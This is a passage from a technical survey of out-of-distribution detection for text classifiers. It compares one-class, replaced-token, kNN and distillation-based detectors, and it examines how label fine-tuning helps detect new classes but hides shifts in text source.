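The simplest representation for these methods is the average of a text's word vectors. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, argue that a collection of texts can have several themes, and that one average may blur them. Their method, context vector data description (CVDD), keeps pre-trained word vectors fixed and works in three steps:

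- Each of several "attention heads" gives every word in the text a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The weighted average of the word vectors is the text's representation m_k for head k.
- Each head has a context vector c_k, which stands for one theme. Training reduces the cosine distance between c_k and m_k over the ID texts, (1 − cos(c_k, m_k))/2, while a penalty pushes the context vectors towards right angles so that they cover different themes.
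- The OOD score is the average of these distances over all heads.

In a detector trained on IMDB reviews without labels, one context vector corresponded to words such as "great" and "excellent" and another to words such as "awful" and "stupid", close to the dataset's positive and negative classes. The review it scored as most anomalous repeated one phrase many times, and perplexity-based detectors tend to accept such text.

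CVDD is easier to interpret than a plain average but not clearly more accurate. Ruff and colleagues grouped the 20 newsgroups into six broad subjects and treated each subject in turn as ID and the others as OOD. The best one-class SVM on averaged word vectors had a higher AUROC than the best version of CVDD on five of the six subjects. For computing, the SVM scored 82.0% and CVDD 74.0%. On Reuters news articles, CVDD scored higher on five of seven topics. Ruff and colleagues also report much higher figures for the single best context vector, such as 88.2% for computing, but they use the labels of the test texts to pick that vector.

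*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren et al., 2021) applies a one-class SVM to the layers of BERT or RoBERTa. The encoders used have 12 layers, each with its own representation of the text, and the best layer for detection varies. With BERT and SST-2-style film reviews as the in-distribution texts, the top layer worked best, with an AUROC of 92.7%. On CLINC150, the bottom layer worked best, with an AUROC of only 64.6%.

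Developers can't identify the best layer without OOD texts, so Xu and colleagues use all 12. For each layer ℓ, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance M_ℓ(x) from the new text x to the mean of all the ID training texts, instead of to the nearest class mean. They also compute the covariance around this single mean. A one-class SVM takes these 12 distances as input, instead of hundreds of features, and learns a weight w_ℓ for each. The OOD score is Σ_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

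With BERT, the method reached an AUROC of 93.3% on the film reviews and 76.7% on CLINC150. Most of the gain on CLINC150 came from the covariance. With Euclidean distances from the same means, AUROC there was 55.3%, barely above chance. When Xu and colleagues trained the encoder further on the unlabelled ID texts by having it predict masked words, AUROC rose by about one point on CLINC150 and 0.3 points on the film reviews.

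Training the encoder to distinguish in-distribution texts from sentences in Wikipedia and books produced a larger gain. Combined with the masked-word training, it raised AUROC on CLINC150 to 82.1%. This version needs no class labels, but it uses outside texts as stand-ins for out-of-distribution examples.

A single mean can fail if the ID texts form separate groups. Suppose the bank's messages form two equal groups at −3 and 3 on a single feature. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9, so every ID text has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1. An OOD text at 0 has a distance of 0, so it looks more typical than any of the bank's messages. Class labels would provide a mean for each group. Without them, some methods find the groups by clustering.

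The errors that Xu and colleagues list arise instead because OOD texts resemble training texts. Their method accepted "what oil is best for chicken" as an ID request, probably because CLINC150 has intents for recipes and cooking times. It correctly rejected a request for help with algebra that a detector using one layer of BERT accepted. Xu and colleagues suggest that the single-layer detector accepted the request because of its familiar opening, "can you tell me how to".

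Other one-class methods train the encoder. Deep support vector data description fixes a centre c and minimises the average squared distance between c and the encoded ID texts. An encoder that maps every text to c brings this loss to zero but cannot distinguish OOD texts from ID texts. CVDD largely avoids this collapse because its word vectors are fixed.

In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used deep support vector data description to detect machine-written text, treating it as ID and human writing as OOD. They reported an AUROC of 98.3% on one dataset, but they also added a contrastive loss with negative examples, so the result doesn't show how well one-class training works alone.

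### Spotting replaced words

A detector can also learn what ID texts look like by training to notice changes in them. *DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) builds on ELECTRA, which trains encoders to find replaced words. *DATE* generates a fixed set of masks, 50 for AG News, each of which marks certain positions in a text. For each training text, it picks a mask and replaces the words at the positions the mask marks. For example, "bank hikes prices before election" might become "bank hikes fees before referendum".

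The network then has to predict whether each token is original or replaced, and which of the 50 masks produced the changes. Both answers are known because the program made the changes, so nobody has to label anything.

To score a new text, DATE leaves it unchanged and averages the probabilities that each token is original:

s(x) = (1/T) Σ_t P(x_t is original)

A low average token probability suggests that a text is OOD. If a network trained on business news assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 to a text's five tokens, the text scores 0.90. A text whose tokens get 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.60. The token probabilities also show which words lowered the score. When sports news was the ID data, the network flagged the political words in a story about Hong Kong.

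The replacements do not need to be plausible. Manolache and colleagues tried using a small language model to choose suitable words, but drawing words at random worked slightly better, with an average AUROC of 90.0% on AG News against 89.8%. Finding the replaced tokens was the more useful task, reaching 89.4% alone against 85.9% for identifying the mask. Using both tasks mainly made training more stable. With only the token task, AUROC could peak early and then fall steeply, which is a serious problem for developers who have no OOD texts they can use to decide when to stop training.

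On the six subjects from 20 Newsgroups, DATE averaged 83.2%, compared with 71.6% for the best one-class SVM and 69.7% for CVDD. Its results ranged from 69.7% for science to 92.1% for computing. The science subject covers medicine, space, electronics and cryptography, and a network trained on such varied vocabulary may flag few words as out of place in posts on other subjects. More generally, DATE has little evidence for detecting an OOD text that uses familiar words in familiar combinations.

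Unlabelled training data may contain OOD texts, since nobody has checked it. Manolache and colleagues tested this by mixing texts from other classes into the training set. When these made up 10% of the set, DATE's AUROC was still 0.9 points higher than that of its best competitor trained on clean data. Mai and colleagues ran a similar test with up to 15% OOD texts. The label-free contrastive loss, which treats two encodings of the same sentence as a matching pair, was the most robust of their three training tasks.

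### Measuring the distance to stored texts

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score needs no training on the ID texts at all. Developers pass each ID text through a pre-trained encoder, store the representations, and do the same for each new text. The OOD score is the distance from the new text to its k-th closest stored text:

s(x) = ‖h − h_(k)‖

Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours avoids the problem with a single mean. In the example with groups at −3 and 3, the OOD text at 0 is three units from its nearest neighbours, while each ID text is very close to its own.

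The choice of k matters if the stored texts include mistakes or rare topics. Suppose the bank's log contains one customer's question about cat food. A new question about cats may lie 0.05 from that message but more than 0.5 from all the others. The detector accepts it with k = 1 but rejects it with k = 3. But if only two customers have ever asked about a legitimate service, a detector with k = 3 may also reject the third customer's question. The method also has to keep the training data available, which for CLINC150 and the standard BERT encoder means 15,000 representations of 768 numbers each.

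The main weakness is that the distances reflect general pre-training rather than the task. Two messages can be close because they have similar wording or length, even though one falls outside every intent. Mai and colleagues compared kNN on a model's representations with using the model's training loss as the score. kNN could generally detect texts from held-out classes, but the loss had a higher median AUROC. When they used averaged word vectors instead of the model's representations, a one-class SVM worked better than both kNN and Mahalanobis distance.

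Developers can combine almost any encoder with any of these distance or boundary methods. *Text-ADBench* (2025) pairs ten detectors with 33 embeddings, including some from large language models, which makes 330 combinations for each dataset.

### When pre-training gets in the way

The kNN score relies entirely on pre-training, whereas Manolache and colleagues train DATE from scratch so that it has not already learned about the OOD texts. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that both options have drawbacks for detectors that use perplexity.

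A language model's pre-training data covers a huge range of texts, possibly including the OOD test texts or others very like them. Fine-tuning on ID texts makes those texts more predictable but doesn't erase what the model learned in pre-training, so an OOD text can still have a low perplexity.

A model trained from scratch on ID texts has had no exposure to OOD texts. But its representations are shaped only by next-token prediction on a fairly small dataset. Wu and colleagues argue that ID texts therefore spread loosely through the representation space, with some OOD texts among them.

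Their solution is knowledge distillation, in which one model, the teacher, provides training targets for another, the student. The teacher is GPT-2 fine-tuned on the ID texts. The student starts with random weights, also trains only on ID texts, and learns from the teacher in two ways.

First, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In ordinary training, the target after "I have lost my" is simply the word that follows in the text, such as "card". The teacher might instead give "card" 70%, "wallet" 20% and "password" 10%, which also tells the student which other words would make sense. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

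KL = Σ_v p_teacher(v) log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

If the student's probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.20, and it falls to zero when the two sets match.

Second, the student learns from the teacher's internal representations. For each token, the program compares the student's vector at a middle layer with adjusted versions of the teacher's vectors from different layers. It picks the two closest and trains the student to move its vector towards them. This is meant to pass on the way pre-training separates texts with different meanings. After training, developers discard the teacher and use the student's average negative log-probability per token, the logarithm of its perplexity, as the OOD score.

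Wu and colleagues compared the three language models with DATE and with Xu and colleagues' method. They ran both methods themselves, using BERT for Xu and colleagues' method. For SST, the ID texts are excerpts from film reviews, and the OOD texts come from four unrelated datasets, including image captions and newsgroup posts. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | CLINC150 | SST | ROSTD | Newsgroups: computing | Newsgroups: recreation | Newsgroups: science |
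|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 77.5 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 86.4 | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| DATE | 83.4 | 82.2 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 89.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 87.6 | 74.4 | 63.2 |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 91.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 91.3 | 85.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-2, distilled | 92.5 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 69.8 |

Training from scratch beat fine-tuning in every column, by as much as 11 points on the recreation newsgroups. Distillation added a smaller gain of 0.8 points on CLINC150 and almost nothing on ROSTD. With a threshold that catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, the distilled model still wrongly flags 27.2% of the valid ones, compared with 33.8% for the fine-tuned model and about 66% for both DATE and the method of Xu and colleagues.

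On SST, when Wu and colleagues started the student from pre-trained GPT-2 instead of random values, AUROC fell from 98.0% to 94.1%, and the share of ID texts wrongly flagged rose from 9.5% to 31.7%. Removing the training on internal representations lowered AUROC less, to 97.1%.

These results show that starting from pre-trained weights hurts this kind of detector, but they don't show that GPT-2's training data included the OOD texts. A model that has learned general English would assign high probability to an ordinary image caption even if that caption wasn't in its training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need OOD texts written after the model's pre-training.

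The advantage of the distilled model also depends on the dataset and the encoder. On AG News, Xu and colleagues' method had a higher AUROC for three of the four classes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because AG News texts vary more in length, which makes perplexity fluctuate but affects a representation of the whole text less. When Xu and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, their method reached 99.9% on SST, above the distilled model's 98.0%, but only 80.1% on CLINC150.

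## Do labels help against new classes, and against new kinds of text?

Two studies from 2023 suggest that fine-tuning an encoder with class labels makes semantic shifts easier to detect and background shifts harder. A question to the bank's assistant about a mortgage is a semantic shift, because none of the assistant's intents covers it. If the bank connected the assistant to its email inbox, customers' much longer messages about the same lost cards and balances would be a background shift.

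Chen et al. and Uppaal et al. ran similar experiments. Both used RoBERTa-base to measure how far test texts lay from the ID training texts, then fine-tuned the encoder on the labelled ID texts and measured the distances again.

Chen and colleagues used four pairs of ID and OOD datasets for each kind of shift. They fine-tuned for five passes through the training data and averaged results over five runs with different random seeds. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes and used nine pairs, although their abstract counts eight. In seven of the nine, the OOD texts come from a dataset for another task.

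Uppaal and colleagues report single runs. They repeated two pairs three times, but the averages match the single-run figures to the third decimal in every column, which is very unlikely for independent fine-tuning runs. The repeats therefore show little about how much results vary by chance.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' FPR95 results in percent. Twitter is a collection of tweets and Jigsaw is a collection of Wikipedia comments, both labelled as toxic or not. For the two news datasets, the OOD texts come from classes that Chen and colleagues left out of training.

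| ID texts | OOD texts | Mahalanobis, pre-trained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | kNN, pre-trained | kNN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | out-of-scope requests | 73.3 | 12.3 | 70.7 | 13.5 |
| ROSTD | out-of-scope requests | 31.3 | 1.1 | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| News Category | other classes | 90.1 | 58.2 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| AG News | other classes | 87.6 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| **Semantic shift, average** | | **70.7** | **33.9** | **63.9** | **32.8** |
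| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 1.5 | 56.8 |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4 | 88.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7 | 96.3 | 80.0 | 95.6 |
| **Background shift, average** | | **29.9** | **81.0** | **28.7** | **81.0** |

With either score, fine-tuning roughly halves the share of texts from new classes that the detector accepts. Fine-tuning nearly triples the share of texts from a new source that the detector accepts.

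The kNN columns show the effect of labels more clearly, because the Mahalanobis score uses labels to compute class means even before fine-tuning. The two scores still give almost the same averages.

### New classes

Fine-tuning with labels lowered FPR95 on all four semantic-shift pairs, but it remained much higher on news than on intents. With Mahalanobis distance, the fine-tuned encoder averaged 6.7% on the two intent datasets and 61.1% on the two news datasets. A news site using this detector would still accept about three in five articles from classes absent from the training data.

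AG News is hard even with fine-tuning, which raises AUROC only from 61.5% to 73.5%. But pre-trained features do not always fail on new classes. On ROSTD, the encoder reaches an AUROC of 95.2% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still makes a practical difference there, because it lowers the share of out-of-scope requests that the detector accepts from about 31% to 1%.

Uppaal and colleagues tested detection of new classes by splitting the News Category dataset into known and unknown categories. With the kNN score, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 81.6% to 92.5% and lowered FPR95 from 84.5% to 46.5%.

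However, the cross-entropy row for News Category in their main table is probably wrong. It is identical to the row for the supervised contrastive loss in all eight columns, and the paper does not explain why. The two losses differ in the appendix, which lists results after every pass through the data. After the tenth pass, the contrastive figures match the main table almost exactly, but the cross-entropy figures do not. Most likely, someone copied the contrastive row into the cross-entropy row by mistake. According to the appendix, cross-entropy had a kNN AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 48.9%, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

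The choice of known classes may matter as much as fine-tuning. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa on part of News Category. They merged its 42 categories into 17, trained on the seven largest and used the other ten as OOD. Their kNN detector reached an AUROC of 80.1%. Chen and colleagues, who trained on five classes, got 84.8%. Across the three studies, AUROC ranges from 80.1% to 92.5%, slightly more than the 11 points that Uppaal and colleagues gained by fine-tuning. Training details also differ between the studies, so the choice of classes may not explain the whole range.

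The measured benefit of fine-tuning with labels also depends on how the pre-trained encoder represents a text as a vector. Chen and colleagues' main results use the vector of a marker at the start of the text. When they instead averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers, the pre-trained encoder's FPR95 on new classes with Mahalanobis distance fell from 70.7% to 47.5%. The fine-tuned encoder, still using the marker's vector, had an FPR95 of 33.9%, so its advantage shrank from 37 percentage points to 14. Much of the apparent benefit of labels came from using a vector that represented the text poorly in the pre-trained encoder.

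### New kinds of text

The largest reversal in the table is for film reviews. With the short reviews of SST-2 as ID, fine-tuning the encoder raises the share of long IMDB reviews mistaken for ID from almost none to about nine in ten. Uppaal and colleagues tested only the opposite direction, with IMDB as ID, and found the same pattern. Their FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.4% to 61.8% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

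A few bad training runs probably don't explain these results. When Chen and colleagues summed the Mahalanobis scores of five encoders fine-tuned with different random seeds, average FPR95 under background shift was still 80.6%.

But the pairs may make pre-trained encoders look stronger than they are, because many of the OOD texts can be identified by length alone. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 reviews, and Wikipedia comments average 68 tokens against 17 for tweets. In the four semantic-shift pairs, the average lengths of ID and OOD texts differ by at most two tokens. A detector that only counted tokens might do well on the film reviews. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to fine-tuning, which they say removes general features such as length. A harder test would use texts of similar length, for example short film reviews against short restaurant reviews.

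Length doesn't always help. With Wikipedia comments as ID and tweets as OOD, every detector that Chen and colleagues tested did badly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the comments, the best detector, Mahalanobis distance on the pre-trained encoder, also accepted 73.7% of the tweets (its FPR95), and the others accepted between 80.0% and 96.9%. The best detector's AUROC was 83.8%, so it still ranked most pairs of a comment and a tweet correctly. A likely reason for the high FPR95 is that some Wikipedia comments are very unusual, so a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of them also accepts most tweets.

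The amount of harm also depends on the encoder. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT and with the large version of RoBERTa, again using Mahalanobis distance:

| Encoder | Semantic shift, pre-trained | Semantic shift, fine-tuned | Background shift, pre-trained | Background shift, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 75.0 | 33.1 | 60.6 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 70.7 | 33.9 | 29.9 | 81.0 |
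| RoBERTa, large | 83.6 | 34.6 | 58.7 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning changes performance in the same direction for all three encoders. They differ a great deal before fine-tuning but perform almost identically after it. Under background shift, fine-tuning lowers performance by 51 points with the base version of RoBERTa but only about 25 with the other two. The headline result therefore comes from the encoder that is best at detecting new kinds of text before fine-tuning.

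### Texts from another task

A cross-task shift combines the other two, so fine-tuning could both help and harm detection. The harm is greater when the ID texts are newsgroup posts. Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as ID and seven other datasets as OOD. With Mahalanobis distance, the pre-trained encoder had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven and 1.2% on IMDB. After fine-tuning with cross-entropy, FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%.

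The highest of these figures was for RTE, the dataset of sentence pairs. Even the best fine-tuning method for RTE, which combined supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy, accepted 24.8% of the OOD texts. The damage looks much smaller by AUROC, which fell from 100% to 95.2%. Fine-tuning had brought enough RTE texts close to the known classes to make the detector unreliable at a strict threshold, although it had not made RTE texts in general look like newsgroup posts.

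Chen and colleagues also ran a cross-task test with 20 Newsgroups as ID and found an effect in the same direction, with average FPR95 rising from 0.01% to 15.8%. The difference in length may again make the task easy for a pre-trained encoder, since by their count newsgroup posts average 289 tokens and the OOD texts average between 10 and 48. Uppaal and colleagues' pre-trained encoder detected every OOD dataset perfectly except IMDB, whose reviews are almost as long as the posts.

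Results were different when Chen and colleagues used SST-2 as ID. Its reviews are about as long as many of the OOD texts, which include questions, image captions and sentences from translation datasets. The best single detector there was label-aware:

| Encoder and score, SST-2 as ID | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the margin-based loss, Mahalanobis | 29.4 |
| Pre-trained, Mahalanobis | 35.8 |
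| Pre-trained, kNN | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy, kNN | 63.7 |

Only a combination of pre-trained and fine-tuned scores did better. The margin-based loss proposed by Zhou, Liu and Chen did not always perform best. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, its FPR95 was 18.5%, slightly worse than cross-entropy's.

An encoder fine-tuned with labels can also be very good at recognising texts from another task. Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines and used reviews as OOD. Their kNN detector had an AUROC of 99.8% on IMDB, 99.5% on Yelp and 96.4% on SST-2. A difference in length cannot explain the last result, since the headlines and the SST-2 texts both average about ten words. But all eight detectors in this benchmark use a RoBERTa fine-tuned with labels, and there is no encoder that was only pre-trained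 for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures whether the labels helped or hurt.

### Labels, or more training on the same texts?

Labelled fine-tuning trains the encoder on thousands of ID texts and also teaches it which class each one belongs to. Either change could affect detection, so the main table doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

Suppose fine-tuning on the bank's labelled messages lowers FPR95 on new intents from 70% to 30%. The bank could instead train the encoder to predict masked words in the same messages, without labels. If that lowered FPR95 to 35%, labels would account for only 5 of the 40 points, and the bank could save most of the cost of labelling. If it left FPR95 at 70%, labels would account for the whole gain. The difference between the pre-trained and the fine-tuned encoder is 40 points in both cases, so the bank cannot use it to determine how much the labels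 contribute.

In Uppaal and colleagues' "task-adaptive pretraining", the encoder first spends three passes predicting masked words in the ID texts, then ten passes training on the labels with cross-entropy. It therefore uses the labels as much as the other fine-tuned encoders do, so it doesn't provide the missing comparison.

With this method, masked-word training adds very little when labelled training follows it. Across the seven datasets tested against 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance averages 19.2% for cross-entropy alone and 20.0% with masked-word training first. The labelled training may have overwritten what the encoder learned in the earlier stage.

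To separate exposure from labels, researchers would need three versions of the same encoder:

- one with no further training;
- one trained on the ID texts without labels;
- one trained on the same texts with labels.

Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of exposure to the text, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of labels. Both trained versions should get the same number of passes over the training texts. All three should use the kNN score, so that labels cannot affect the score through class means. The researchers should also fix the stopping point in advance instead of choosing it with labelled validation texts.

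Predicting masked words, the label-free training task, mainly trains the vectors of individual tokens and may barely change the vector that summarises the text. A label-free contrastive loss would be a useful second version of the task because it trains the summary vector directly.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested label-blind detectors on BERT and on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of large language models. Detection improved with better encoders, so labelled fine-tuning has a higher standard to beat. The BERT baselines include the masked-word training of Xu and colleagues, so they cover the first two versions, but none of the encoders in the language experiments was fine-tuned with class labels.

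The next table shows which versions each study includes. It also lists the experiments from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, in which Arora and colleagues compared a GPT-2 trained on ID texts without labels to a RoBERTa trained on the same texts with labels.

| Study | No further training | Trained on ID texts without labels | Trained on ID texts with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
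| Chen and colleagues | RoBERTa, BERT | GPT-2 | RoBERTa, BERT |
| Uppaal and colleagues | RoBERTa | none | RoBERTa |
| Arora and colleagues | none | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
| Baran and colleagues | none | none | RoBERTa |
| Barkley and colleagues | BERT, Qwen3 | BERT | none |

No study in the table has all three versions of one encoder.

### Partial evidence

For new classes, results from separate studies allow a rough comparison. Xu and colleagues found that masked-word training raised BERT's AUROC on CLINC150 by about one point. Chen and colleagues found that labelled fine-tuning raised RoBERTa's AUROC on the same dataset by about 15 points, from 82.7% to 97.6%, with Mahalanobis distance. The encoders and exact scores differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the improvement on CLINC150 comes from labels.

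Results with language models are similar. Arora and colleagues scored texts by perplexity under GPT-2 and by the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier trained with labels. On unseen News Category classes, AUROC was 60.2% for perplexity and 78.9% for the classifier. On unseen classes of DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts sorted by subject, the figures were 75.4% and 88.8%. Under background shift, perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of 12 ID/OOD pairs. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, for example, its AUROC was 97.9%, against 66.2% for the classifier.

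This contrast does not isolate the effect of labels either, because the model, training task and score all change together. The perplexity results vary greatly between studies. On CLINC150, Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 50.5% for GPT-2, no better than chance, while Wu and colleagues reported 89.8% for a GPT-2 that they had also fine-tuned on the ID requests. The fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 97.6%, so the advantage of labels is 47 points by the first result and 8 by the second.

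Training without labels doesn't guarantee good detection of new kinds of text either. Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 98.5% with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, but only 34.6% with tweets as ID and Wikipedia comments as OOD. It usually predicted the words of the Wikipedia comments better than those of new tweets, even though it had trained on tweets.

A simulation by Arora and colleagues removes the difference in exposure. They drew ID points with 200 features from two bell curves, one for each class. The classes differed only in the semantic features. One detector used the exact probability of each class at every point, and the other used the exact density of ID points there. Neither had to learn from data, so more data could not have helped either one.

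The detector with class probabilities generally did better when the semantic features shifted. Even large shifts in the background features did not improve its detection, because those features do not affect the class probabilities. The other detector improved as the background shift grew. The trade-off can therefore arise purely from what a score measures. But the simulation has no encoder, so it cannot show how much of the change in a fine-tuned RoBERTa comes from its labels.

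How a loss uses the labels also matters. The margin-based loss and ordinary cross-entropy train the encoder on the same texts and labels. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, again with Mahalanobis distance, adding the margin-based loss lowered average FPR95 under background shift from 81.0% to 51.7%, and raised it on new classes only from 33.9% to 37.6%. More than half of the harm from cross-entropy under background shift could therefore be avoided while still using the labels.

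## Why can training on labels hide a change of domain?

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning with labels strengthens the features that separate the classes and weakens the rest, including those that would reveal a new source. For example, message length doesn't help the bank's assistant tell reports of lost cards from balance queries, but it is the clearest difference between customers' emails and their chat messages.

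Suppose an encoder describes each message by two numbers: its topic multiplied by a weight a, and its length multiplied by a weight b. An email and a chat message about lost cards have the same topic, but their lengths are 5 and 0 on some scale. With b = 1, they are 5 units apart. Training usually penalizes large weights, so if message length doesn't vary with intent, lowering b reduces the penalty without affecting classification. Once b falls to 0.1, the messages are only 0.5 units apart, and a distance-based detector may accept the email. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) derive this result for a linear classifier, whose best solution ignores every direction unrelated to the label.

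The penalty is probably too weak to explain what happens in text encoders. It would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.3% in ten passes through the newsgroup posts, given the learning rate and penalty strength that Uppaal and colleagues list. Interference is a more likely cause. Because the same weights contribute to many features, updates that push two classes apart can also distort features unrelated to the classes.

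### Sentence length and word order

Chen and colleagues looked for this distortion with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a text from its representation. They applied two probes to copies of RoBERTa from different stages of fine-tuning on SST-2. One predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. As fine-tuning went on, both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell, while accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on their other background-shift datasets.

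This evidence is only a correlation. Any two quantities that decline during training will appear related, even if neither causes the other. Word order is an especially doubtful cause, since SST-2 and IMDB both consist of ordinary English sentences. The decline of the word-order probe looks more like an effect of general distortion than a reason the detector misses IMDB reviews.

Detection can also fail when the features still contain useful information. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how a text's representation changes from layer to layer in a language model, and used these measurements to detect hateful tweets as OOD. A classifier trained on labelled examples of hateful and ordinary tweets reached an AUROC of 64.4%. The distance from the ID tweets, computed from the same features, reached 44.4%, which is worse than chance. The centre of the hateful tweets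 was farther away, but they were more tightly grouped, so many of them lay closer to the ID reference than ordinary tweets did. A fine-tuned encoder might likewise retain information about a text's source that a distance score fails to use.

### How much of the effect is length?

IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 reviews, so the pre-trained encoder may partly be detecting length. Across the four background-shift pairs of Chen and colleagues, it does better when the length gap is larger. It is nearly perfect on the film reviews, where the ratio of average lengths is twelve, and much weaker on tweets and Wikipedia comments, where the ratio is four. A length detector would produce the same pattern, but four pairs from two tasks are too few to establish a rule.

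Saghir shows how much length can matter in other text detectors. He sorted texts into bins by token count and kept equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from every bin that contained both. On a collection of text messages with spam as OOD, the AUROC of one score fell from 91.9% to 53.0%. Another fell only from 89.0% to 82.8%, and a third rose from 52.8% to 80.5%, so a difference in length can also make a useful score look close to chance. Matching the lengths changes which texts are tested, and in one of the spam analyses it kept only 30% of them. Saghir notes that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the causal effect of length.

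Matching texts by length would leave few from SST-2 and IMDB. A simpler test would be to cut each IMDB review to about 19 tokens, the average length in SST-2. If the pre-trained encoder still rejected the shortened reviews, it would have to be using something other than length.

There is some evidence that a pre-trained encoder can detect a change of domain. Uppaal and colleagues' encoder rejected nearly all IMDB reviews when the in-distribution texts were newsgroup posts of similar length. But film reviews and newsgroup posts also differ in subject, so this result doesn't show that the encoder could distinguish film reviews from different sources.

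### Limiting how far the encoder moves

If fine-tuning does its harm by distorting pre-trained features, keeping the encoder closer to its starting point should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- RecAdam, an optimiser designed to make fine-tuning forget less of what the model learned in pre-training.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the classification head, the new output layer on top of the encoder. The head can then do more of the adapting.
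- Linear probing before fine-tuning, a method from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Developers first train only the head and then the whole network. An untrained head makes random errors that send large, arbitrary corrections into the encoder, and training it first avoids many of them.

The table gives average FPR95 in percent, using Mahalanobis distance.

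| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Faster-learning head | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.3 | 41.6 |

All three methods help under background shift, as the explanation predicts, but the first two undo less than a tenth of the harm. Starting with linear probing undoes about 40% of it, but also raises the share of texts from new classes that are accepted by about 8 percentage points.

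This is stronger evidence than the probes because Chen and colleagues changed the training and observed the result. It still doesn't show which features matter, since limiting how much the encoder changes preserves information about length, vocabulary, style and everything else together. Probing the three new encoders would show whether the best detector also preserves the most information about length.

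### From one cluster to many

Uppaal and colleagues describe the same change geometrically. In the pre-trained encoder, texts from one dataset form a single cluster, whatever their class. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one cluster per class.

In 20 Newsgroups, before fine-tuning, the centres of different classes were on average 1.5 degrees apart, and a post lay about 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own class, so the classes overlapped almost completely. After one pass of training with cross-entropy, the centres were 91 degrees apart and a post lay about 20 degrees from its own centre. The posts within each class had spread out, but the gaps between classes had grown far more.

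The kNN score gives further evidence of separate clusters. After fine-tuning, detection remained strong until k reached the number of training posts in a class, about 400 to 600, and then dropped. Beyond that point, an ID post's k-th nearest neighbour is in another class's cluster, so its distance becomes more like that of an OOD text. Detection with the pre-trained encoder did not drop in this way.

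Splitting the cluster affects new classes and new sources differently because their texts start in different positions. Articles from an unseen news category start inside the same cluster as the known categories, where a distance score can't pick them out. Fine-tuning pulls the known categories apart and leaves many of the unseen articles in the gaps. On News Category, ID and unseen articles initially differed by only 0.1 degrees in their distance to the nearest class centre. One pass of fine-tuning increased the difference to 12.2 degrees.

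Before fine-tuning, texts from another dataset form their own cluster, far from the ID texts. The fine-tuned encoder maps them towards the known classes they most resemble, and they often end up between those classes. The gaps between classes therefore make unseen articles easier to detect but texts from another dataset harder to detect.

A background shift can be even worse, because the out-of-distribution text does belong to a known class. An enthusiastic IMDB review has the features that mark a positive review in SST-2, so it may land inside the positive cluster instead of in a gap. In plots by Chen and colleagues, IMDB reviews were clearly separate from SST-2 reviews before fine-tuning and almost indistinguishable from them afterwards.

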